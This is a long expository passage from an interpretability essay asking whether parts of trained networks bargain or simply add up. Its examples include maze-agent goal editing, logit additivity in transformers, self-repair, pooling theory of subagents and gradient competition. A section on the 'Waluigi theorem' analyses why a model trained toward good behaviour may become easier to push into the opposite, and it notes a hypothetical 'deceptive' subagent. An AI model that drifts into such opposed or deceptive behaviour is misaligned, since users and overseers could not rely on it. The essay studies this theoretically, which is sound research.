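The network has no memory, so its action probabilities depend only on the current picture. This rules out any bargain in which one goal concedes now for a return later. Suppose a corner circuit gave way at one junction in exchange for a cheese circuit giving way at the next. If the mouse could reach the second junction with or without that concession, the picture would be the same in both cases, and so would the probabilities. The cheese circuit's concession can't depend on whether the corner circuit conceded earlier, so the corner circuit has nothing to gain by conceding first.

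The network can't reliably carry out an obvious compromise, which is to visit the corner first and then go back for the cheese. This order would serve both goals, since reaching the cheese ends the run. But in a maze without loops, the mouse has to return along the same corridor, where it would see the same pictures as on the way out. The network would then have to favour opposite directions in response to the same picture.

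Any trade across steps would therefore have to be stored in the weights, as a rule that determines which goal prevails in each picture. Training could produce a rule that favours the cheese when it is close and the corner otherwise, but the circuits couldn't change that rule during a run, so it could be a bargain only in the thin sense.

A settlement within one forward pass wouldn't need memory. Parts that extend over several layers could, in principle, adjust to each other before the network produces an action. They have little opportunity to do so in this network, because the convolutional layers combine information from nearby squares, and only the last few layers combine information from the whole maze. Mini and colleagues did not look for such adjustments.

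### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

In the comments on the original post, one reader asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. The experimental results fit that reading, since moving the cheese should change such a belief and editing the belief should send the mouse to the wrong place.

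The objection matters because bargaining requires competing goals, and a belief is not a goal. A buyer who is told that the house has burned down will stop bidding, but he still wants a house just as much. Subtracting the cheese vector may likewise remove information that any part of the network could use. If so, the experiment would not show whether a cheese-seeking part had lost influence to another part.

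Turner replied that motivation has to consist of simpler operations that don't look like motivation on their own. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a place, which is the cheese's location whenever there is cheese. A channel that marks the location is part of that computation. Another reply pointed out that several channels encode the cheese's position but seem to encourage pursuit under slightly different conditions, so they are more than copies of a single belief.

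The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to simple parts, but doubted that editing a more capable agent's beliefs would reliably control it, since the agent might respond to a false belief with a complicated plan. On this view, the agent's values are whatever one could edit to change what it aims for across many situations.

The maze network may be too simple to show whether a network's parts can bargain or only add up their influences. During training, the cheese's position was useful only for reaching the cheese, so training did not favor representing the position separately from the tendency to move toward it. If an agent sometimes had to avoid the cheese, researchers could look for a part that turns attraction into avoidance without changing the representation of the cheese's position. That part would be a better candidate for something with a stake in the outcome.

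### Later work on goals in trained agents

Later studies have examined agents with more goals, and some with memory. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a network trained to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. The same channels responded to all four targets, at different levels. In a test maze without locks, where any order was possible, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time. Because the goals share channels, it is hard to identify separate parties to a bargain. However, the edit pushes the activations outside their usual range, so it may not work through the network's normal way of choosing.

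*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, published in June 2025, looked for goals in a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. This agent can access a store of its past observations, so the same barrier to trades across steps does not apply. The researcher trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the agent's activations what it would do next, such as which item it would gather. These probes did no better than probes given only the game itself, and attempts to steer the agent with them failed.

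Editing the weights worked better. The researcher gave copies of the agent extra training on a single goal, such as killing cows or making torches, and moved only the most-changed weights into the original. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the specially trained copy. When the original received the weights for two goals at once, it mostly pursued both. The researcher suspected that these weights strengthen immediate, shard-like associations. Although the agent had memory, the researcher found no sign of long-term planning that could be redirected to new goals, or of deals between its goals.

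Other trained agents do plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism by which a network plans in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one step to the next, so it could in principle keep a record of a concession. But planning for a single puzzle doesn't require two goals to trade anything.

The most direct evidence for addition comes from a larger set of maze agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to seek objects of a particular colour and shape. Some learned one goal and others learned two in succession. Each agent then chose between pairs of objects, most of them pairings it had never faced. For 108 of the agents, the researchers gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict which object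 in a pair an agent would choose more often. The predictions were correct for about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

Brown and Young also built a model that computes each object's score by adding values for its features, and predicts those values from the agent's training history. In a simplified version, where all features are equally easy to learn, training on a goal changes the values by

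w_new = w_old + φ (T − φ · w_old) / n

Here w lists the values of the features, φ has a 1 for each of the goal's n features and a 0 for the rest, and T is the target score. Suppose T is 4 and all values start at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, red already supplies 2 of the 4 points, and the remaining 2 are split equally, so red rises to 3 and cross to 1. Diamond stays at 2. The agent would then choose a black diamond over a black cross about 73% of the time, even though it was trained most recently on a cross.

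The experiments showed both patterns. Early goals persisted, and features the agents already valued inhibited the learning of new ones. In the model, cross gains little value only because red leaves less of the score to account for. Nothing in the calculation represents resistance, though someone might describe the result as an established shard keeping out a new one.

The additive model fitted the choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, including one with interactions between pairs of features. This is evidence only about behaviour, but it is much stronger than the evidence from fitting a sum to a single choice, because one set of feature values has to account for an agent's choices across 276 pairs. The fit is imperfect, and all the agents have the same architecture and the same kind of task.

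## Language model outputs as a pool of subagents

Researchers had to infer from their edits whether influences in the maze network added up, but a language model's architecture guarantees some of the addition. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every token in their vocabulary a logit, a score for how likely it is to come next. Each component can add to those logits or subtract from them.

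Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) treat a sum of this kind as a group of subagents in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They prove that every member can be better off in the group than alone, which fits Ngo's broader case for seeing agents as coalitions. Whether this result describes a deal that suits every member depends on how a transformer's components combine and on what "better off" means.

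### The running total

A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). The vector passes through a stack of layers that contain attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while MLPs are small networks that process the vector at one token. Each of these components computes a new vector and adds it to the existing one. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

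After the last layer, the network divides the total by a number S that measures its size, then multiplies it by a fixed matrix W to get the logits. If the components contribute c₁ to cₙ, the logits are

z = W(c₁ + … + cₙ) / S = Wc₁/S + … + Wcₙ/S

The second form shows how much each component adds to each logit, which researchers call the component's direct effect. Suppose S is 2 and three components contribute 6, 3 and −1 towards "Italy". Their direct effects are 3, 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to a logit of 4.

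This looks like the weighted sum described earlier, but the contributions are not fixed in advance. Each component computes its contribution from the text and from what earlier components have added:

cᵢ = fᵢ(text, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

The components could therefore affect one another in complicated ways before the final addition.

### How a model recalls a fact

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how a model completes sentences such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The sentence contains two clues. The subject, the Colosseum, suggests Italy and Rome, while the relation, "country", suggests Italy and Spain. They found four mechanisms that use these clues:

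- subject heads attend to the subject and promote facts about it, whatever the question;
- relation heads attend to the relation and promote many answers of the right type;
- mixed heads attend to both and add the two kinds of contribution together;
- MLPs promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

The subject heads often promote irrelevant facts. For example, one promotes "basketball" even when the sentence is about which country Michael Jordan comes from. The relation heads largely ignore the subject. Replacing the outputs of the top relation heads with outputs from other prompts did not make the model perform worse on average.

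The correct answer gets the highest probability because both sets of heads raise its logit. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of Italy and Rome, and the relation heads add 2 to those of Italy and Spain. Italy ends up with 4 and the others with 2 each, so softmax gives Italy a probability of about 79%. With the subject heads alone, Italy and Rome would be equally likely.

Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if several components independently raise the correct answer's logit, their overall effects on the logits differ, and the sum of those effects favours the correct answer even where a single component might not. They illustrate this with a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6, although no part of it tests for that directly. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the logit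 for "no" is always 1.5. The "yes" logit is 2 for the number 12, which exceeds 1.5, but only 1 for the number 8.

The subject heads would promote Italy just as strongly if the relation heads promoted only Spain, even though the result could look from outside like two specialists settling on the one answer they can both accept. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that combining several simple circuits is easier for models than building one that takes many steps. Softmax also allows some support for wrong answers without taking much probability from the correct answer, as long as the correct answer ends up well ahead.

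The study used a small, hand-written set of facts, and preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. A later paper, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), found that early attention layers in Qwen-based models contribute more than MLPs to recall at the last token of the subject. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined how models list several correct answers to a question without repeating any. Most attention heads helped to some extent with both promoting and suppressing tokens, while MLPs used the earlier answers to suppress repeats and promote new answers.

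### What happens when a component is missing

If components only added fixed amounts, removing one would lower a logit by exactly its direct effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the drop is often much smaller. They gave 1,209 factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. To remove an attention layer's contribution, they replaced its output with its output from a different prompt. They then measured the change in every later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer.

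In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was missing. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

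A fixed rule could produce the MLPs' response, without a substitute taking over the missing layer's work. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to a logit and an MLP always subtracts a third of whatever that layer adds, so the total is 2. Without the attention layer, the MLP subtracts nothing and the total is 0, so removing a contribution of 3 lowers the logit by only 2.

Even a true backup can follow a simple rule. In a toy model by McGrath and colleagues, the backup adds nothing if the first component's output is normal, and otherwise supplies the missing amount. They don't know why such backups develop. One conjecture is that training occasionally breaks a component, so networks that can tolerate the loss do better. If so, the backup exists because it helped the whole network, and its activity is no evidence that it has interests of its own.

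Some of the repair comes from the division by S rather than from other components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up as a drop in the final logit. If a head added 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They estimate that possibly 30% of self-repair comes from the division by S. Suppose a head contributes 1, the rest contribute 9 and S is 2, so the logit is 5. Removing the head would lower the logit to 4.5 if S stayed the same, but the total is now smaller, so S might fall to 1.9. The logit would then be about 4.7, even though the other components contribute the same as before.

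Rushing and Nanda also found that self-repair is incomplete and erratic. The network might compensate well for a head's removal on one token and hardly at all on another, and sometimes removing a head improved the prediction. They doubt that a single mechanism explains these results. The size of the effect also depends on what researchers substitute for the removed head's output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the usual replacements, such as zeros or an average, as different doses of one intervention, and its subtitle refers to the "semblance" of self-repair.

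*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) examines this compensation more closely with two experiments on Pythia-410M. The first removed, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. Backup heads contributed more, while the heads that normally suppress copied tokens gradually stopped doing so. The second experiment left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct connections to selected later heads. The backup heads then hardly responded, or contributed slightly less, so losing that direct signal is not enough to trigger the backup. This kind of test could help identify a strict bargain, in which blocking the connection between two parties should affect the deal.

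### Components that gate and react

Layers also respond to one another in an intact network. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. Layers further apart showed no opposition on average. The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

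To check that one layer's output causes the next layer's correction, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution up and down. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and at intermediate scales the opposition changed roughly in proportion. When they removed it, the next layer often pushed in the direction the missing contribution would have taken. The next layer cancelled some parts of a contribution almost completely and strengthened others by about half.

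They suggest that a layer proposes several candidate features and the next layer rejects those that don't fit the context. For example, in the number "1,808,202", a layer might propose "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as readings of the final "202", and the next layer might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this interpretation directly. Even if they are right, the proposal isn't an offer in the bargaining sense, because neither layer is known to gain or lose by the outcome. The rejection also can't change what the first layer does, because that layer has already processed the token and information in a forward pass flows only towards later layers.

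The correcting layer behaves more like the parent birds described earlier, each of which adjusts its effort to its partner's by a fixed formula. Here, though, only the later layer adjusts, applying a formula set by training to whatever it receives.

Components can also gate one another, meaning that one controls how much another contributes. An attention head computes a weighted average of information from different tokens, and the weights depend on the running total. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit for "Rome" when it attends only to "Colosseum". If it gives that token a weight of 0.1 instead, it adds only 0.3, provided the other tokens contribute nothing to "Rome". An earlier component can therefore increase or decrease the head's contribution by changing its attention. Even the subject heads, which promote the same facts whatever the question, sometimes depend on the relation in this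 indirect way.

The parts of a network can also change each other's contributions without bargaining. A gate multiplies another part's contribution, and a layer can correct for one, but neither has to prefer a particular result or predict how the other part will respond. The final logits are still a sum, though removing one term can change the others.

### Subagents as probability distributions

Lee and colleagues describe a language model's output as a pool of subagents, without addressing how the network produces the logits. In their theory, a subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next tokens. They borrow from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it tries to bring about. For example, an agent that likes cats assigns a high probability to seeing itself stroke one.

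There are two standard ways to combine such distributions, each with weights β₁ to βₙ that add up to one. Linear pooling averages the probabilities:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

Logarithmic pooling raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and divides by a constant Z so that the pooled probabilities add up to one:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

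log P(o) = β₁ log P₁(o) + … + βₙ log Pₙ(o) − log Z

A member's log probabilities differ from its logits only by a constant, which doesn't affect softmax. Logarithmic pooling therefore gives the same output as adding the members' weighted logits and applying softmax. Suppose one member has logits of 2 and 0 for two options, another has 0 and 1, and each has a weight of one half. The combined logits are 1 and 0.5, which give the first option a probability of about 62%. The members' own probabilities for it are 88% and 27%, and pooling these logarithmically also gives 62%.

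The theory applies to transformers in this way, but we have to choose the weights when we divide a network's actual sum into weighted members. The network adds each component's direct effect in full, without weights that total one. To treat two components as equally weighted members, we have to double each one's logits, so that half of the result equals its original contribution. If we choose other weights, the same components correspond to different members.

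The logarithmic pool resembles a compromise in some ways. It is the distribution with the smallest weighted total of Kullback–Leibler divergences from the members, where divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It also gives each member something close to a veto. If one member gives an option 50% and another gives it 0.01%, then with equal weights a linear pool gives it about 25%, while a logarithmic pool gives it only 0.7% before normalisation. But that low figure comes from multiplying by a very small number, not from a member withholding agreement until it gets better terms.

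### When every member gains

Lee and colleagues define a subagent's welfare from an outcome as its log score, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. They choose this measure because language models are trained to maximise the log probability of their training text. But that objective applies to the output of the whole network, and doesn't reward a component for raising the probability of the tokens to which it gives the highest probability itself.

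They then compare a member's average score when the pool produces the outcome with its average score when its own distribution does:

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

E_P means the average over outcomes drawn from P. If Δᵢ is positive, member i gains by joining the pool.

With only two possible outcomes, no pool of differing members can benefit all of them. If a member gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the member's gain is

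Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

A member gains only if the pool gives the member's most likely outcome a higher probability than the member does. But the pool's probability always falls between its members' highest and lowest, so at least one member loses. For instance, if two members give the first outcome 90% and 60%, their equally weighted logarithmic pool gives it about 79%. The second member gains 0.08 and the first loses 0.25.

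Linear pooling can't benefit every member either, no matter how many outcomes there are. It is equivalent to choosing a member at random and letting it decide. The mixture is more uncertain than its members on average, and Lee and colleagues show that the members' weighted average gain must be negative whenever their distributions differ.

With three or more outcomes, some logarithmic pools make every member better off. In the proof, every member is almost certain of the same outcome, but each has a different second choice. The following example has the same pattern, with two equally weighted members, A and B. The scores use natural logarithms, and a score closer to zero is better.

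| What produces the output | First option | Second option | Third option | A's average score | B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 | −0.375 | −0.458 |
| B alone | 0.900 | 0.020 | 0.080 | −0.458 | −0.375 |
| Linear pool | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.417 | −0.417 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.360 | −0.360 |

To calculate the logarithmic pool, take the square root of the product of A's and B's probabilities for each option. This gives 0.90, 0.04 and 0.04, which add up to 0.98. Dividing by 0.98 gives the last row. A's average score is then

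0.918 × log 0.90 + 0.041 × log 0.08 + 0.041 × log 0.02 ≈ −0.360

Each member does better than it would by producing the output alone. They agree on the first option but disagree about the other two, so multiplying their probabilities makes those two less likely on balance.

A mutual gain is not evidence of a deal, because neither member has offered or accepted anything. A member can also gain without a partner, since its score rises whenever the output concentrates on the option to which it gives the highest probability. For example, doubling A's logits would change its distribution to about 0.992, 0.008 and 0.0005. Its average score, measured against its original probabilities, would rise to −0.126, a much bigger gain than it gets from pooling with B.

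The baseline of acting alone also differs from a bargainer's fallback, which is the single outcome both sides get if they fail to agree. A's baseline is that A alone determines the output, and B's is that B alone does, so the two can't both happen. If failure to agree meant tossing a coin for control, the expected value for each would be −0.417.

Testing for a bargain within this theory also requires adding something to it. The test keeps the parties' stakes the same and changes what happens if they don't agree. In this theory, a member's distribution represents both its preferences and what would happen if it acted alone, so changing one changes the other. If an outside rule supplied a separate fallback, the pooling formula's output wouldn't depend on it, just as an ordinary weighted sum wouldn't.

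Lee and colleagues prove that some sets of members are incompatible, meaning that no positive weights produce a pool that suits them all. Suppose one member gives 98% to the first of three options, another gives 98% to the second, and both give 1% to each of their other two options. Pooling them with equal weights gives the first two options about 48% each, which leaves both members much worse off than alone. No other positive weights make both members better off than alone.

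Lee and colleagues also show that a member can benefit from joining a pool while a subagent inside that member loses. They compare this to a person whose aims fit a group's but whose desire to sleep conflicts with the group's wish to be productive. A benefit to a coalition therefore doesn't show that each of its parts would have agreed to join.

### Many sets of members for one output

A network's output alone can't identify its subagents, so researchers can't decompose the output to find them and then ask whether they bargain. By Theorem 11 in Lee and colleagues, any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of members from two up, all different from one another and from the pool. This holds even if the weights are fixed in advance, provided at least two are positive.

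With two equal weights, the construction is easy. Choose almost any distribution Q as the first member. The second member is then

R(o) = P(o)² / Q(o), divided by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one

Pooling Q and R cancels Q and leaves P. Suppose the model's output P gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If Q is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), R is about (0.77, 0.18, 0.05), and a member that favours the first token seems to have outweighed one that favours the third. If Q is instead (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), R is about (0.83, 0.04, 0.13), and the conflict seems to involve the second token, although the model's output is the same.

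Fixing some of the members in advance doesn't solve the problem, because Lee and colleagues also prove that one can generally start with any members and add others that restore the original output. A researcher could therefore include a "deceptive" subagent in a model's decomposition even if nothing in the model corresponds to it.

Requiring every member to gain would rule out some decompositions but still leave more than one. A and B from the table produce an output of (0.918, 0.041, 0.041). Two other members, with probabilities of about (0.871, 0.116, 0.013) and (0.871, 0.013, 0.116), produce the same output. Both also gain, as each one's average score rises from −0.426 to −0.392.

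Researchers need evidence from inside a network to identify parties that exist in it. The factual-recall study began with actual attention heads and measured what each contributed. But self-repair complicates this approach, because a head's contribution in the intact network doesn't show how the other heads would behave if it were removed.

### The Waluigi theorem

The Waluigi effect is the reported tendency of a language model trained to have a good property, such as helpfulness, to become easier to push into the opposite behaviour. It is named after a Nintendo character, the less agreeable rival of Luigi. Lee and colleagues try to explain the effect with their pooling theory, in which it follows from adding up influences and does not require a bad persona that fights back.

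They start with a set of members that pool to the model's present output. Each member has a profile, which records how much it favours each outcome compared with its own average:

vᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o) − E_P[log Pᵢ]

For small changes in the weights, the change in the log probability of an outcome is approximately

log(P′(o) / P(o)) ≈ Δβ₁v₁(o) + … + Δβₙvₙ(o)

where P′ is the new output and each Δβ is the change in a member's weight. Two members are opposed if their profiles tend to have opposite signs. More exactly, the average of their product under P, written ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, is negative.

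Suppose training increases Luigi's weight by δ while the total change in the log probabilities stays no larger than ε. If ε is small enough, something must offset Luigi's added influence. When Waluigi is the only opposed member and no other member's loss of weight helps to offset Luigi, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least

(δ‖v_L‖² − ε‖v_L‖) / |⟨v_W, v_L⟩|

Here v_L and v_W are Luigi's and Waluigi's profiles, ‖v_L‖ is the size of Luigi's profile, and the formula leaves out a small error term. If δ is 0.1, ε is 0.02, ‖v_L‖ is 1 and ⟨v_W, v_L⟩ is −0.8, then Waluigi's weight must rise by at least (0.1 − 0.02) / 0.8, or 0.1.

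The theorem therefore assumes that the model's total behaviour stays almost the same. Lee and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. Training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and a pool in which every member gains keeps that property under small changes. But developers who train a model to be more helpful usually want its behaviour to change. Once the permitted change is as large as Luigi's added influence, the theorem no longer implies any increase in Waluigi's weight.

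Even when behaviour is nearly fixed, Waluigi doesn't have to gain weight. The weights must add up to one, so if Luigi and Waluigi both gain weight, other members must lose some. Lee and colleagues state the special case in which Waluigi is the only opposed member and none of the rest lose weight. Read literally, those conditions can't hold together with the small limit on change, because any weight Luigi gains would have to come from Waluigi. The result does hold if the lost weight comes from members that are exactly neutral towards Luigi. Lee and colleagues' more general inequality also allows a different benevolent member to lose weight and offset Luigi's gain.

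If several numbers must add up to nearly the same total and one of them rises, the others must fall or a negative one must become more negative. This doesn't involve Waluigi responding to Luigi. Any output can also be decomposed in many ways, so the same change in a model might increase Waluigi's weight under one decomposition and involve no Waluigi under another.

In a second theorem, Lee and colleagues compare two ways to make bad outcomes less likely with only a small change to the model. One strengthens Luigi directly. The other first brings out Waluigi and then suppresses it, which by their calculation lowers the probability of bad outcomes more. The calculation is again a first-order approximation, and it assumes that Waluigi corresponds to a direction that training can suppress.

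They offer this analysis as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have identified a mechanism in any particular model. "Luigi", "Waluigi" and "persona" are informal names for parts of a probability model, which need not correspond to a circuit or even to anything a person could interpret. To show that a real model has a Waluigi, researchers would have to find a component that promotes the bad behaviour, then check whether its influence grows as training strengthens the good behaviour.

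## Two strategies that compete during training

Supervised training adjusts every component of a network to reduce the same number, the loss, which measures the error in the network's output compared with the correct answer. Once one component has removed most of the error, little is left for a second to learn from, so the second may stay small even if it could have removed the error by itself. Researchers call this competition, and the result can look like a settlement between the two.

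### Dividing one target between two components

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, its output is a² + b², and the correct output is always 1. The loss is the squared error:

L = (1 − a² − b²)²

Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of η, one step gives

a_new = a · [1 + 4η(1 − a² − b²)]

b_new = b · [1 + 4η(1 − a² − b²)]

The factor in brackets depends only on η and the remaining error, so it is the same for both weights and the ratio between their contributions never changes. If a² starts at 0.04 and b² at 0.01, the contributions end at 0.8 and 0.2.

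The components' starting sizes determined the 80–20 split, though someone who saw only the finished network might think the components had negotiated it. If b had trained alone, b² would have reached 1.

The loss is zero when a² and b² are 0.8 and 0.2, but also when they are 0.5 and 0.5, or 1 and 0. Training favours none of these divisions, so neither component has a stake of its own. We could still count growth as good for a component, which would give a and b opposite interests, but those interests would have no effect on gradient descent. There is also no disagreement outcome, because if b² had stuck at 0.1, a² would have grown to 0.9 and the loss would still have reached zero.

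The split changes if one component learns faster. With twice the step size for b, b² grows by a factor of about g² in the time a² takes to grow by a factor of g. Growth stops when

0.04g + 0.01g² = 1

which gives g ≈ 8.2. The contributions are then about 0.33 and 0.67, so the component that started with a fifth of the output ends up with two thirds. In Rubinstein's model, the player who loses less by waiting also gets the better deal, but only because the other player foresees the cost of refusing. Here b gets more simply because it has grown more by the time the error runs out.

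According to *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), a network with two competing circuits can come to rely on the one that is slightly ahead at first, even if the other would eventually have made better predictions. This can happen when the network learns which circuit to rely on faster than the circuits themselves improve.

### Starving a circuit of gradient

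*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this kind of effect. In one experiment, the researchers brightened the dog pictures in a training set and darkened the cat pictures, and the network learned to classify by brightness alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a simpler example of a network sorting points on a plane into two classes. After a slight shift in the points, horizontal position was enough to separate the classes, and the network did not use vertical position. Examples that it already classified correctly contributed little gradient, so further training on them taught it little else.

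The size of the effect is known for one simple case. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied a two-layer transformer that has to complete a pair of tokens. It can memorise which tokens usually go together, or it can look for an earlier occurrence of the pair in the text. The memorising circuit develops first. Once it is fully formed and the vocabulary is large, the gradient that reaches the look-up circuit shrinks to a fraction

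f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

of what it would otherwise be. Here f_r is the share of queries about rare tokens, which the network can't memorise, and f_v is the share of the remaining queries where the usual partner is wrong. If both are 10%, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. The look-up circuit learns only from the cases that memory can't handle, so it develops later.

### A strategy that appears and then fades

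Competition can also come with something that looks like help. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers, with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contains two images with their labels, followed by a third image, the query, which the network has to label. There are 12,800 classes of character, each with 20 images and a label that stays the same throughout training. One of the two labelled images always belongs to the query's class. The network can therefore answer in two ways:

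- matching, or in-context learning, which finds the labelled image that resembles the query and copies the label beside it;
- recall, which uses a memory of the label that goes with the query's class, finds that label in the sequence and copies it.

Singh and colleagues call the second strategy "context-constrained in-weights learning", because it depends on a memory stored in the weights but works only if the right label is in the sequence. To see which strategy dominated, they swapped the two labels in test sequences. A network that matches gives the swapped label, while one that recalls gives the label from training. Matching dominated at first. The strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and then recall dominated.

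Both strategies use the same second layer, whose heads attend to a label and copy it to the output. They differ in the first layer, where some heads attend from each label to the preceding image when the network matches and to the label itself when it recalls.

The researchers confirmed this by swapping layers between copies of the network saved at different points in training. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier copies, those copies behaved much as before, except at the very start of training, so matching still rose and fell. When they put the first layer from a given moment into later copies, those copies kept behaving as the network had at that moment. The change from matching to recall therefore happened almost entirely in the first layer.

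Singh and colleagues then tested whether recall helps matching develop. They trained a new network on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, so that only matching would work. It made little progress for a long time. When they gave it the second layer from the finished recall network and kept that layer fixed, it learned to match quickly.

But the finished network had gone through a matching phase, which might have shaped its second layer. To rule this out, they trained another network on sequences that only recall could solve, and borrowed its second layer instead. A new network could learn matching with a layer taken between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training, but not with one taken earlier or later. They think the later versions had become too specialised for recall.

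Recall can also keep matching from appearing at all. When the researchers moved the recall-only network to the ordinary task early in its training, matching appeared for a while and then faded, but it never appeared when they moved the network late.

### Shared parts and a shared loss

"Coopetition" comes from game theory, where it describes competitors who also cooperate. Singh and colleagues give the example of early Hollywood studios, which competed for talent and audiences but negotiated together with the labour unions. Each studio had its own profits and could presumably have refused to join the others. The two strategies in the network share a single loss, and the experiments suggest that there is no agreement between them that either could refuse.

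The borrowed second layer gave its full benefit even though its weights were frozen and it could not adapt to the new first layer. The new network also had no working recall strategy that could have aided matching or stopped aiding it. Matching needed a part that copies labels, wherever that part came from. This fits *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022), a theoretical account of learning as a race between pathways through a network, in which pathways that reuse more of the same representations learn faster.

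Matching benefited from parts that were forming for recall, but it does not seem to have helped recall in return. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues made matching impossible by stopping the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token. Recall still developed much as usual, so there is no sign of an exchange between the two.

Their mathematical model reproduces the rise and fall of matching with one loss:

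L = (E_match + μ) · E_recall + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

E_match is the error of a mechanism built from three lists of numbers, a, b and c. E_recall is the error of a mechanism built from d, b and c. The mechanisms cooperate because both need b and c, and progress on those lists helps both. They compete through the last term, which the researchers added to represent the conflict in the first layer. This term penalises the network for having both a and d, and the larger d is, the faster the term's gradient shrinks a.

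In the simulation, d has 160 numbers and a has only 20, so recall develops more slowly and matching appears first. With the constant μ set to 0.1, even perfect matching leaves some loss for recall to remove, so a falls back to zero as d grows. When μ is zero, matching still appears first but then stays, because it leaves nothing for recall to improve.

This suggested that matching would persist in a real network if it were as accurate as recall. Singh and colleagues changed the training sequences so that the relevant labelled image was identical to the query, rather than another image of the same character, and matching persisted. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer, although matching fades much more slowly in networks of that size even without it.

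"Cooperation" and "competition" describe whether one strategy's growth speeds up or slows down the other's, which is more than saying that two circuits overlap. But the shared parts and the shared loss are enough to explain both effects. Neither strategy has to predict what the other will do, and no result depends on what would happen if they failed to agree.

Musat and colleagues use the words in a similar way. A three-layer transformer can form its look-up circuit from the heads in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, and they call the first two circuits cooperative because they share a part of layer 1. Which circuit won depended on the network's initial weights, but not in an obvious way. The first circuit seemed to need a large starting value for a weight that belongs only to the third. Musat and colleagues suggest that the third circuit holds back the second, which leaves more for the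 first to learn. This effect follows from the initial weights and the gradients, although it resembles an alliance against a common rival.

Components can also make up for a contribution that another stops making. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a competitive phase, in which attention heads learn the same pattern, followed by a cooperative phase, in which one of them can learn a new one. By its equations, if four heads each supply a quarter of what the first pattern requires and one stops contributing, the other three each grow to supply a third. The missing contribution leaves an error that causes this growth, just as a² would grow to make up for a smaller b².

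### When the network affects its own training data

In ordinary supervised training, a component can change the error on an example but cannot affect which example comes next. In reinforcement learning, the network's actions affect what it experiences, and therefore which components the learning rule strengthens. In Udell's binge-drinking example, avoiding the bar would also prevent further reinforcement of the alcohol shard.

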